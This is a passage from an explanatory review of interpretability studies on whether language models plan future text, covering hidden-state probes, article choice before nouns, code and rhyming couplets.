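| Model given all the text so far | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

An empty prompt gave a similarity of 0.20, and an empty prompt plus the first five tokens of the real paragraph gave 0.50. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore describe the decoded information as equivalent to about five tokens of future text. They mean that the hidden states helped about as much as seeing those tokens would have, not that the next five words could be read off from them.

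In one of their examples, the original paragraph described the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto. The linear map produced a "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019" in Cologne, and the transplant produced a template with the placeholders "[Year]", "[Date]" and "[Location]". Both decoders recovered the announcement of a conference, but the name, date and city were mostly missing or wrong, so there is little sign that the model had determined these details at the break.

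The match in subject is weaker evidence than it looks, because a paragraph in an article about poetry will probably be about poetry, and a hidden state that only records the topic so far would also score well. Pochinkov and colleagues partly addressed this with Gemma-2-9B, using texts whose second paragraph changes the subject, for instance from blockchain to Mayan architecture. They transplanted the hidden states of tokens around the break and measured how similar the text the model then generated was to the second paragraph. Across 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity was 0.12 with states from before the break, 0.48 with those at the break and 0.65 with those after it.

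The hidden states at the break indicate the new subject, but those just before it hardly do, so Pochinkov and colleagues call the model "relatively myopic". Inserting a break five tokens early raised the similarity to 0.45, though the effect varied a lot and appeared only in some cases. The break itself may sometimes prompt the model to retrieve the next topic. In a related experiment, the prompt specified the topics, asking for a paragraph on cleaning a house and then one on either kidney disease or monster trucks. Mixing hidden states from the two versions showed that layers about 60% to 80% of the way up had the most influence on the decoded topic. This experiment does not test whether the model chooses a topic in advance, because it can look up the one the user has already named.

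An outline of the whole text was harder to recover. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map from the hidden states at the end of the prompt to the embedding of a short outline of the coming response. The decoded outlines matched the subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even minimal details. For a text about the discovery of the extinct human species *Homo floresiensis*, the decoded outline began with the "discovery of small-scale dinosaurs". The model may have had no outline, or a linear map may have been unable to extract it. The embedding method was also designed for sentences, and compressing a full outline into one vector could have lost some details.

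### Properties of a whole response

The broadest claim comes from Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They argue that hidden states at the end of the prompt encode properties of the entire response, and they tested six:

| Property | What the model had to do | What the probe predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Answer a general request | Number of tokens |
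| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in steps | Number of steps |
| Character choice | Continue a story with a new animal | Which of four animals |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose | Which of five options |
| Answer confidence | Analyse a hard question, then choose | Whether the choice is correct |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a claim, then take a position | Whether the position fits the facts |

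Dong and colleagues used two datasets for each property, such as GSM8K and MATH for the reasoning steps. They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (two versions of Llama, one of Mistral and one of Qwen) and the base model behind each. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. For every task, they chose the model layer and probe size that worked best on validation data, then tested the probe on unseen examples.

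In the chat models, the predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the actual values. The correlations were weaker in the base models, so Dong and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens this kind of information. On the other four tasks, the probes beat random guessing in both types of model. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the story-animal task. Their probe did nearly as well on the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-3 as on Llama-3 8B, with F1 scores close to 0.6, but stayed below 0.5 on the other Qwen-3 models. Guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25.

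Probes trained on one dataset still worked on the other, though less well, so they were not just relying on quirks of a single dataset. Larger probes were hardly better than ones with 8 to 32 hidden units, which suggests that the probes computed little of the predictions themselves. Within each model family, predictions of length and animals improved with model size, up to 72 billion parameters.

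But beating random guessing is weak evidence of planning, because most of these properties depend on the prompt, and a person who read only the prompt could predict some of them too. A harder maths problem needs more steps, and a request for an essay gets a longer answer than a request for a date. A probe could predict whether the model will answer a medical question correctly by detecting how obscure the question is. That would be useful for spotting likely errors, but the model would not have planned to be wrong. The probes could predict correctness from nearly every layer after the first few, but they predicted the animal and the chosen option best from later layers. One would expect this if correctness depends on the question and the other two depend on something the model computes from it.

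The dataset may also have made the task easier. Dong and colleagues added examples with responses cut off several tokens before the animal or the chosen option appeared. On these examples, a probe can use the partly written answer as well as the prompt.

They also probed for the animal and for the correctness of the answer at regular intervals through the response. Probe accuracy was high near the start, dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end. They interpret this as the model first setting a global direction, then concentrating on local wording, then returning to the overall goal. Later positions can still attend to the earlier hidden states in the cache, so the dip does not mean that the model lost the information. The recovery may occur simply because the words already written leave fewer possibilities open.

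Finally, Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their answer in tokens before giving it, and compared each estimate with the length of the response the same model had written in a separate run. The correlation was close to zero for base models, even with worked examples in the prompt. Chat models did slightly better, but still far worse than the probes. Dong and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain more information about the response than the models can report. However, few texts mention token counts, so the models might be better at estimating length in paragraphs or pages.

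### Changing the hidden states at the end of the prompt

Dong and colleagues say it is still an open question whether these representations influence the response. For the story animals, Hanna and Ameisen's patching test suggests that the representations have little influence, since fewer than 10% of stories switched to the other story's animal.

The patch covered every layer, so it included whatever the probe had detected at the last token of the prompt. It also forced the new sentence's first word to match the other story's, and the model could attend to the replaced states as it wrote the rest. The animal still changed in fewer than 30% of cases, and some of those changes were to a third animal.

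The main objection to treating successful probes as evidence of planning is that they may only be picking up hints in the prompt. If so, the labels may have made the probe's task easier. Dong and colleagues always took the most probable token, so each prompt had exactly one correct label. If a model only slightly preferred a fox to a rabbit, the label would still be "fox" every time. Dong and colleagues suggest either averaging over several sampled responses or training probes to predict the whole range of outcomes, which would reveal such cases.

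The test does not completely rule out a plan. It included only one of the models Dong and colleagues studied, Llama-3 8B, and the patch affected that model more than it affected the Qwen models. The patch also covered only one position, so a plan spread across earlier words of the prompt could have survived. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the last token does not control the animal, but weaker evidence that no plan exists anywhere. Patching more positions would not easily settle this, because patching enough of them would replace the whole story, and a different story naturally leads to different animals.

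### The number of tokens left

Response length is the only property on Dong and colleagues' list that an intervention has clearly affected. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes on chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict how many tokens remained. On ordinary language, the probes' errors were 0.57 to 0.88 times those of a statistical baseline. Merzouk and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B along the probe's direction on school maths problems. Adding the direction made the answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter.

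The model's hidden states therefore contain a direction that predicts and affects the answer's length. This is better evidence of planning than a probe alone, but it doesn't show that the model has planned the content of the extra text. Steering might lengthen an answer just by making the model less likely to stop, or by making it explain each step more fully.

The estimate also changes as the model writes. Merzouk and colleagues found that when a model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction to its reasoning, the predicted remaining length rose by more than 70 tokens on average, compared with an average drop of 0.7 in the baseline. If the model had fixed the length when it finished reading the prompt, writing "Wait" should not have changed the estimate so much. Probing during the response also gave better predictions than relying on the last token of the prompt. The direction seems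 to track how much work is left, given everything written so far, including mistakes the model has just started to correct.

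## Choosing a word to fit one that comes later

English has "a biologist" but "an accountant", so the right article depends on the word that comes after it. A language model has to write the article before the noun. If a representation of "accountant" causes it to write "an", the model has planned one word ahead and chosen the article to fit. The article is a convenient test because it has only two forms and a simple rule determines which is right.

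An early attempt to explain this choice, *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, examined GPT-2 Large, an old OpenAI model. The prompt first described someone picking a pear from a pear tree, then ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%, but preferred "a" when "lemon" replaced "apple". Patching showed that information about "apple" reached the word "picked" in layer 26, and that a single neuron in layer 31 then promoted "an". Restoring that neuron alone recovered half of the difference between the two prompts. But "apple" was already in the prompt, so the model may have reacted to the word without selecting it as the next noun. GPT-2 Large was also generally poor at the task. In a sample of about 10 million tokens, "an" occurred 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times.

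### From the job description to the article

Hanna and Ameisen avoided this problem by describing a noun without naming it. Each prompt began with a solved example to establish the pattern: "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". Qwen3-14B continues with "an", and its circuit has three main steps:

1. The job description activates features for accountants and accounting.
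2. These activate features that promote the beginning of the word "accountant", such as "acc".
3. These in turn activate features that promote the article "an".

The accounting features seem to be the ones that represent the concept in any text, so they are not specific to planning. They serve as a plan here because other features use them to select the article.

Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and also tested the behaviour of a 32-billion-parameter model. They used three tasks, each with a common form and a rarer one:

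| Task | Example | Prompts | How often models chose the rarer form when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | "Someone who handles financial records is" → "an accountant" | 458 (105 need "an") | Never at 0.6B and 1.7B; over 80% at 14B |
| is/are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" → "is 1" | 360 | Rarely at 0.6B and 1.7B, about half the time at 4B, always from 8B |
| el/la (Spanish "the") | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" → "el pulpo" (the octopus) | 411 (188 need "la") | Improves with size but never above 60% |

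A model that always wrote "a" would be right on 77% of the first task's prompts, so overall accuracy would hide the difference between the models.

The small models could do the arithmetic, but they had trouble with "is" because they did not use the answer to choose the verb before it. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the right verb, every model gave the right number. When they supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, which produced sentences like "there are 1 dog".

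The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did much worse when the prompt already contained the wrong verb. After "is", they tended to write "1", whatever the correct result was. These models were better at choosing a verb to suit the coming number, but also more likely to change the number to suit a verb in the prompt. Either process could produce a grammatical sentence, but changing the number made the answer false.

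### Removing and amplifying the planned noun

To test the circuit, Hanna and Ameisen searched for planning features automatically. A feature qualified if it was active on the prompt's last word and either promoted the expected noun or responded to that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features' activations to zero on prompts that a model had answered correctly, and multiplied them by five on prompts where it had failed.

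Zeroing the features made "an" less likely on prompts that needed it, and amplifying them made it much more likely. Zeroing randomly chosen features occasionally did some harm, but amplifying random features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect on prompts that needed "a". The model seems to write "a" by default and to need the noun's representation only to write "an". A model that correctly writes "a biologist" therefore provides little evidence of backward planning, even if it does plan when it writes "an accountant".

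Amplification also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they already had the link from noun to article. These models had many active planning features when they correctly wrote "an" and noticeably fewer when they failed. The two smallest models had very few in either case, and the 14-billion-parameter model had many in both. So part of the improvement with size seems to come from activating the noun's representation more reliably.

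### Two simpler explanations

The accounting features might promote "an" directly, because their output vectors resemble the one for "an". Together with a general tendency to write an article here, that would be enough to produce the right form without any intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features fixed. Removing the planning features then did less harm, and amplifying them hurt as often as it helped, so most of the effect must pass through other features.

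They also amplified the noun features in the middle of unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence against a direct link between the noun features and the article. It also suggests that activating a noun's features is not enough to make the model write the words that lead up to the noun, and that the surrounding text must already call for an article.

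Alternatively, the model may store "an accountant" as one unit, like a long word that contains a space. Writing "an" would then involve no more planning than writing the first syllable of "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is much less likely to be a stored unit.

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives stronger evidence that models do not choose the article by recalling stored phrases. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, Kim and Lee found a single direction in the token vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. They identified this direction using regularly spelled words, and it also correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university". They then created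 500 artificial tokens, varied each one only along this direction, and asked the models to translate a Chinese sentence containing the token into English. The preferred article shifted from "a" to "an" as the token moved towards the vowel side. Because these tokens had never appeared in the training data, the models could not have memorised phrases containing them.

The artificial token was visible in the prompt, so this experiment tests how models apply the rule, not whether they anticipate a noun. To test anticipation, Kim and Lee used Wikipedia text and a linear map similar to Pal and colleagues'. They applied the map to the hidden state just before the article, and its top five predictions included the word after the article about 90% of the time. Changing that hidden state along the sound direction switched the article in 84% to 90% of cases. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 82% and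 86%.

These results are weaker evidence of planning than they first appear. A hidden state that is about to produce "an" also predicts a word starting with a vowel, whatever that word is. Changing the sound direction might therefore change the article directly rather than through a particular anticipated word. The switches occurred only in the last layers, which fits either explanation. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their method does not identify the exact computation.

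Kim and Lee also kept only passages where the model's top predictions for both the article and the next word were correct, so they measured how models choose the article when they succeed, not how often they succeed. This explains how models of 1 to 3 billion parameters could do well in their study while Qwen-3 models of similar size never wrote "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's. This kind of planning therefore doesn't begin at a fixed model size.

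### Spanish, Chinese, French and Italian

In Spanish, removing or amplifying the planning features had little effect, mainly because few were active. The active ones responded to the English word for the noun, and English nouns have no grammatical gender to determine "el" or "la". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is less capable in Spanish than in English and Chinese.

Their Chinese experiment was more successful, though it used only ten sentences. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the noun determines which one is right. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and added those for another's. The measure word changed to match the added noun in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. About half of the effect remained when they held the other features fixed. They think some measure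 words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun features promote them directly, so the first of the simpler explanations may be partly right for Chinese.

Kim and Lee repeated their anticipation test with a French and an Italian model. Steering switched the article between "le" or "la" and "l'" in 75% of the French cases, and between "un" and "uno" in 66% of the Italian cases. These forms depend on the sound of the next word, whereas Spanish "el" and "la" depend mostly on gender. The difference from the Spanish results could therefore come from the models or from the grammar.

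### Planning an answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested whether steering a model towards a different noun also changes the article before it. They used ten pairs of nouns, such as "elephant" and "whale", where one takes "an" and the other takes "a". Two solved examples in the prompt ("a bicycle" and "an airplane") led the models to answer with an article and a noun. For each noun, they computed a steering vector from 13 questions that strongly suggested that noun. They tested the vector on other suggestive questions and on neutral ones that suited both nouns, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

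Maar and colleagues applied the vector at a single token near the end of the question, choosing the position and layer that worked best for each model. The best position was usually the last word, although the question mark worked better for Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions. In all 23 models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, steering changed both the nouns and the articles in the intended direction. It was quite effective on neutral questions, but on suggestive questions the new noun appeared much less often than when a question asked for it directly. They conclude that the planned answer is probably spread over several positions and layers.

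However, the steering vector may contain more than the answer. Questions about elephants mention different things from questions about whales, so the vector could also change the model's representation of what the question asks. The model might then work out a new answer a token or two later. It would still have chosen the article to suit the noun, but the steering result would be weaker evidence that it had settled on an answer by the end of the question.

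In a smaller experiment, Maar and colleagues asked Gemma3-27B questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and began its answer with "Now there". Steering on the question mark gave mixed results:

| Correct answer | Steered towards | Verb changed | Number changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "is 1" | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| 1 | "are 3" | 52.8% | 0% |

For the question about the keys, steering produced "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. When Maar and colleagues wrote "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1". The new verb alone therefore did not cause the new answer, which suggests that the steering vector changed a representation of the answer. Steering in the other direction often changed the verb but never the answer, as if it affected only the grammar. Each answer had only ten test questions, so a few prompts could account for much of either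 result.

### Planning and improvisation in code

Code offers more varied cases, because a program often needs particular words early so that a later one will fit. Nainani and colleagues studied the first 60 problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B solved from MBPP, a standard benchmark of short Python problems. They looked for features that promoted a later token and applied their suppression test. They classified 13 problems as planning and 11 as improvisation, but the results for the other 36 were unclear.

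In one programming problem, the model must find the largest number that a list of digits can form. Its solution begins with "digits", followed by a command to sort the list. Just before the model wrote "digits", a feature in layer 17 was already promoting "sort". When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model began with "max_num =" instead, never sorted the digits and produced a program that failed the tests. The model seems to have written "digits" first because it was going to sort the list.

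Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to write a function to compute a tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Suppressing features that promoted "2" made it write an incorrect recursive function instead of using the formula. But the earliest of these features was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the opening instruction "Write a function to find". The model cannot attend to later tokens, so the hidden state at "find" could not have contained any information about which number the function had to compute. The feature therefore cannot have been a plan for this formula, even though it passed the test. Nainani and colleagues note that some features passed although only one of the ten tokens they promoted most was related to the task. Their count of 13 may therefore be too high.

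Nainani and colleagues also ran the base version of the model, before instruction tuning, on the 24 classified problems. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. On the tetrahedral problem, the base model had features promoting "2" and others promoting a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features produced the correct program. They conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans it can already form. The planning problems may also have been harder, and they included only problems that the tuned model had solved, so the base model could not have outscored it.

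## Planning the end of a line: rhyming couplets

In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the first line limits which words can end the second. That final word comes about eight tokens after the line break, much further ahead than the noun after "an". A model could write the second line freely and look for a rhyme only at the end, but it might then find none that makes sense. It could instead pick a rhyme early and write towards it.

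The clearest evidence of planning comes from one of Anthropic's Claude models. Studies of open models mostly find that the rhyme depends on hidden states at the end of the first line, but their results differ on whether the line break holds a plan and whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it.

### The "rabbit" couplet

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, wrote the second line of a couplet. The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

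They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. In this kind of transcoder, one feature can contribute to the output of several layers. Starting from the word "rabbit", they worked backwards to find the features that had made it likely. They expected improvisation, with features for sound and features for meaning combining just before the last word. But an important part of the circuit was on the newline token, before the second line began:

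1. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
2. These activate features at the newline for words that could end the second line, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" features then activate other features at the end of the second line, which promote "rabbit" as the next word.

The model therefore represented at least two possible endings before it wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped it choose the word "like" by activating features for comparisons, which usually respond just before phrases such as "like a". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit". Maar and colleagues give "His hunger was a powerful habit" as an example of such a line. It doesn't need "like" because hunger can literally be a habit, whereas a line ending in "rabbit"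 has to compare the two.

### Moving, replacing and injecting the planned word

To find where the plan mattered, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, intervening on one token at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. They also had the model rewrite the whole line 500 times under each of several interventions, and the structure of the line changed to suit the new ending.

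In a broader test, the researchers injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" into the model on a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with the "green" injection and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" with the "rabbit" injection. Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme, and the rest of the line adapted to it. One of the published examples counted as a success ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as much as the word.

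The 70% figure is for endings that the researchers supplied. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features that the model had activated by itself in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned. The researchers also say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their case studies as proof that a mechanism exists. The couplet is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but it does not show how often the model does so.

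*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) repeated the experiment on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different tool, a natural language autoencoder. This tool consists of two language models. One turns a hidden state into a written description, and the other reconstructs the hidden state from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

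At the newline after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into hidden states and took the difference between them, Δ. They then added this difference to the model's real hidden state h at the newline:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector, so α sets how large the change is relative to h. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", in roughly equal numbers. One example was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

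The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be imperfect. The edit also replaced the carrots with cheese, so it may have altered the model's representation of the first line as well as the planned ending. The written descriptions sometimes include invented details, so the steering is better evidence than the descriptions themselves. The experiment covers only one couplet, but it supports the earlier finding with a second model and a method that does not depend on transcoder features.

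### Changing the rhyme in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect Claude's hidden states, so they have looked for the same mechanism in open models. The easiest place to change the rhyme is the last word of the first line.

Maar and colleagues used ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night" or with "king". They computed steering vectors from 85 first lines per family and sampled 50 second lines for each of 20 test prompts. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the second line's rhyme in all 23 models. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering, and the exceptions already rhymed poorly. Instruction-tuned models generally rhymed better than base models and showed stronger signs of planning.

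In Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the transcoder's rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without intervention, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.

Ma and Rui replaced the last word's hidden states in every layer at once with states from a prompt that had a different ending. This redirected the rhyme in 76% of samples for Qwen3-32B, 85% for Gemma-3-27B and 75% for Llama-3.1-70B. It worked in only 1% of samples for the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 15% for the next smallest.

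Changing a prompt word's early hidden states is much like changing the word itself, which makes these results less surprising. If a prompt ended in "pain" instead of "sick", any model that can rhyme would rhyme with "pain", whether it planned the rhyme in advance or chose it only on reaching the end of the line. The interventions show which word determines the rhyme, but not when the model chooses the ending.

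They also mostly control a sound, whereas the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku represented particular words. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme. Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than steering between rhyme families did. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning a specific word may emerge in larger models.

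### The line break

The newline token is the same after any first line, so any information about the rhyme at that position must have come from earlier tokens. If changing that information changes the rhyme, the model is using a representation it built before starting the second line.

Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme strongly from the newline only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui also found a causal site at the newline in Gemma3 27B, but in none of the other 13 models they patched, which did not include Gemma2. They used five pairs of prompts, such as one ending in "fright" and another in "fear", and sampled 20 completions per pair for each layer and position.

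In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word changed the rhyme, but patching the newline did not. Around layer 30 of 62, this reversed. Patching the newline had its largest effect at layer 33, where it redirected 63% of the samples. That estimate is uncertain because it comes from only five prompt pairs (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Steering on a larger set of prompts gave the same pattern, with success rates of 85% to 95% between layers 30 and 40. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the newline had almost no effect in any layer.

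Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the newline, the strongest head puts about 99% of its attention on the last word of the line. Patching only the top three heads did almost nothing, but patching all five redirected 46% of samples. In a stricter test, they changed the last word and kept only the effect this had on the five heads' outputs at the newline. This redirected 57% of samples, or about 90% of the effect of patching the newline's entire hidden state. The heads apparently copy information about the rhyme from the last word to the newline, where later positions can read it.

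Size alone does not explain which models do this. Llama-3.1-70B has no such site, although it is more than seven times as large as Gemma2 9B. Nobody has identified the difference in architecture or training that explains which models have one.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first reported that two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, had a planning site like Claude 3.5 Haiku's. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme. In one poem, injecting a feature for "around" at the last token raised the word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, while injecting it anywhere else had no effect. Jacopin corrected the interpretation in July 2026. The effective position was the end of the prompt, right before the rhyme word, where an intervention can promote the word directly without any plan. The newline had no causal effect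 in either model.

Jacopin's follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), ended the prompt at the line break, so the model had to write the whole last line. Injecting a word's feature at the newline in Gemma 2 2B made the new line start with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but hardly changed the rhyme. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", begins with the injected word and ends with the original rhyme. The line ended in the injected word's rhyme group 38 times, compared with 21 times without steering. Excluding lines that ended in the injected word itself reduced these counts to 23 and 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

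Jacopin had chosen features that directly promote a rhyme word, so the test could have missed a plan in another form. In a second test that did not depend on features, Jacopin took pairs of poems whose text up to the line break differed only in the last word, and replaced the newline's hidden states in every layer with those from the other poem. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without patching, again too small a difference to rule out chance. The newline's hidden states differed slightly between the two poems, so they contained some trace of the preceding word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

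Jacopin no longer concludes that these models improvise. Patching the newline would have no effect if the model gets the rhyme directly from the last word of the previous line, whether or not it then plans ahead. Maar and colleagues, and Ma and Rui, also found no strong effect at the newline in the smallest models.

Jacopin raises the broader concern that moving an intervention along the prompt may identify the position with the most direct effect on the next word, rather than the position where the model makes a choice. Randomly chosen features also tended to have their strongest effect at the last token, though their effects were far smaller. The concern is weaker for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the newline was several tokens before the word that changed.

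The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Models | Does the last word of the first line control the rhyme? | Does the line break? | Do the words in between lead up to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No effect from planned-word features there | Yes | Yes, in the examples shown |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | No test | Yes, about half the time | No systematic test |
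| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Yes, in all | Strongly in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B only | Yes, in all |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes, mainly at 8B and 14B | No separate test | Little evidence |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Yes, in most | Only in Gemma-3-27B | No test |
| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6B to 2.6B | No effect from rhyme-word features there | No | No sign of it when steering at the line break |

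### Whether rereading the first line counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit in the larger Qwen-3 models that mostly becomes active late in the second line. In one example, given the first line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", Qwen-3 14B wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of planning at the start of the second line. About halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, and the model copied the features for the sound "-ayed" into the second line. These sound features stayed active until the model wrote "laid".

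Interventions supported this account. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the features for the approaching end of a line, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens early, sometimes several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Hanna and Ameisen also suppressed the features that mark the end of the first line, which the models use to find the rhyme sound. Accuracy on couplets that the models had previously rhymed correctly then fell below 20% in all but the smallest model.

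The rhyme sound was available from the start, but the model mostly used it near the end. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning because representations at the end of the first line determine the final word. Maar and colleagues' definition also covers this case, since it requires only an early representation of some property of the later word. Read literally, Ma and Rui's definition makes the last word of the first line a causally active planning site in most of their models. But they describe these models as conditioning on the rhyme word and use the term "planning" only for the newline.

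To show planning, a study needs evidence that the model prepares for a rhyme or uses its sound to choose the words leading up to it. Rereading earlier text is not enough, or almost any dependence on that text would count as planning, such as choosing "she" because of a name in the previous sentence. Finding information about the sound "-ayed" in the hidden state at "stayed" is not enough either, because that information would probably be there in a news report too, where no rhyme is coming.

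Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is also active at the newline after a first line with that ending, but not at the newline after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. This suggests that its activity at the first newline is preparation for the coming rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the newline, and steering at that position does not work in that model.

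Maar and colleagues found that Gemma3 27B could still rhyme well when they prevented later positions from attending to only the last word or only the newline, but not when they blocked both. The model seems to keep the rhyme information in both places, which would explain why steering the newline is slightly less effective than steering the last word in models where the newline matters.

They also found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that carry the rhyme information into the second line. Both heads attend to the first line's last word and the newline throughout the second line, but they affect the choice of words only at some positions, usually near the end. After a first line ending in "brick", the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring", and was more likely to finish with "every trick". When they steered it towards rhymes with "pain", "sun and rain" became the more likely ending.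 Replacing only the outputs of these two heads recovered 89% of this effect for this couplet, and between 59% and 93% across the four couplets studied. The change begins at the word after "enduring", so the heads influence the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

### Two tests of backward planning

Maar et al. and Hanna and Ameisen both tested Qwen3 models but reached different conclusions about backward planning. Their tests address different questions.

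In their regeneration test, Maar and colleagues remove the first line and the last word of the second, then have the same model supply a new last word. If the model is given "And stood for years, enduring every" without the line about the brick and still tends to choose a word that rhymes with "brick", the remaining words make that rhyme more likely. They compare the result with how often words from other rhyme families appear by chance.

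In all 23 models, the original rhyme family came back more often than expected by chance. Steered lines brought back the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines brought back the original one. Gemma2 9B, for example, first wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steering towards rhymes with "night" changed the line to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words "bathed in a golden" make "light" a natural ending even for someone who has not seen the first line.

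In their context-swap test, Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line the same and used two versions of the second line, one that the model wrote normally and one that it wrote while steered towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word from both versions, then steered the model towards the new rhyme and asked it to complete each one. If steering had made the model prepare for the new rhyme earlier in the line, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered version. It was about equally likely to produce the rhyme after either version.

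| | Regeneration test | Context-swap test |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Removed | Kept |
| Steering while the model chooses the last word | Off | On, in the main comparison |
| What it compares | The intended rhyme with chance | The new rhyme after steered and unsteered wording |
| Result | Above chance in all 23 models | Little or no difference |

If the words before the rhyme make a suitable ending somewhat more likely, the regeneration test can detect this because nothing else in the text points to the rhyme. The context-swap test could miss a modest effect from the wording because the model is being steered towards the new rhyme, with the steering features amplified to seven times their original strength. The test also counts any correct rhyme as a success, whether or not the sentence makes sense. For example, a model steered towards "-ight" could complete "where true joy will" with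 "ignite" and score as well as it would after a line written to end in "light".

Hanna and Ameisen also tested completion without steering. The model produced the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after the original wording, but only about 60% after the steered wording. This could mean that the original wording led up to the original rhyme, but the figure for that wording was bound to be high because they had selected couplets that the model originally rhymed correctly. Their method also missed some rhyme features, so traces of the original rhyme may have influenced the steered lines.

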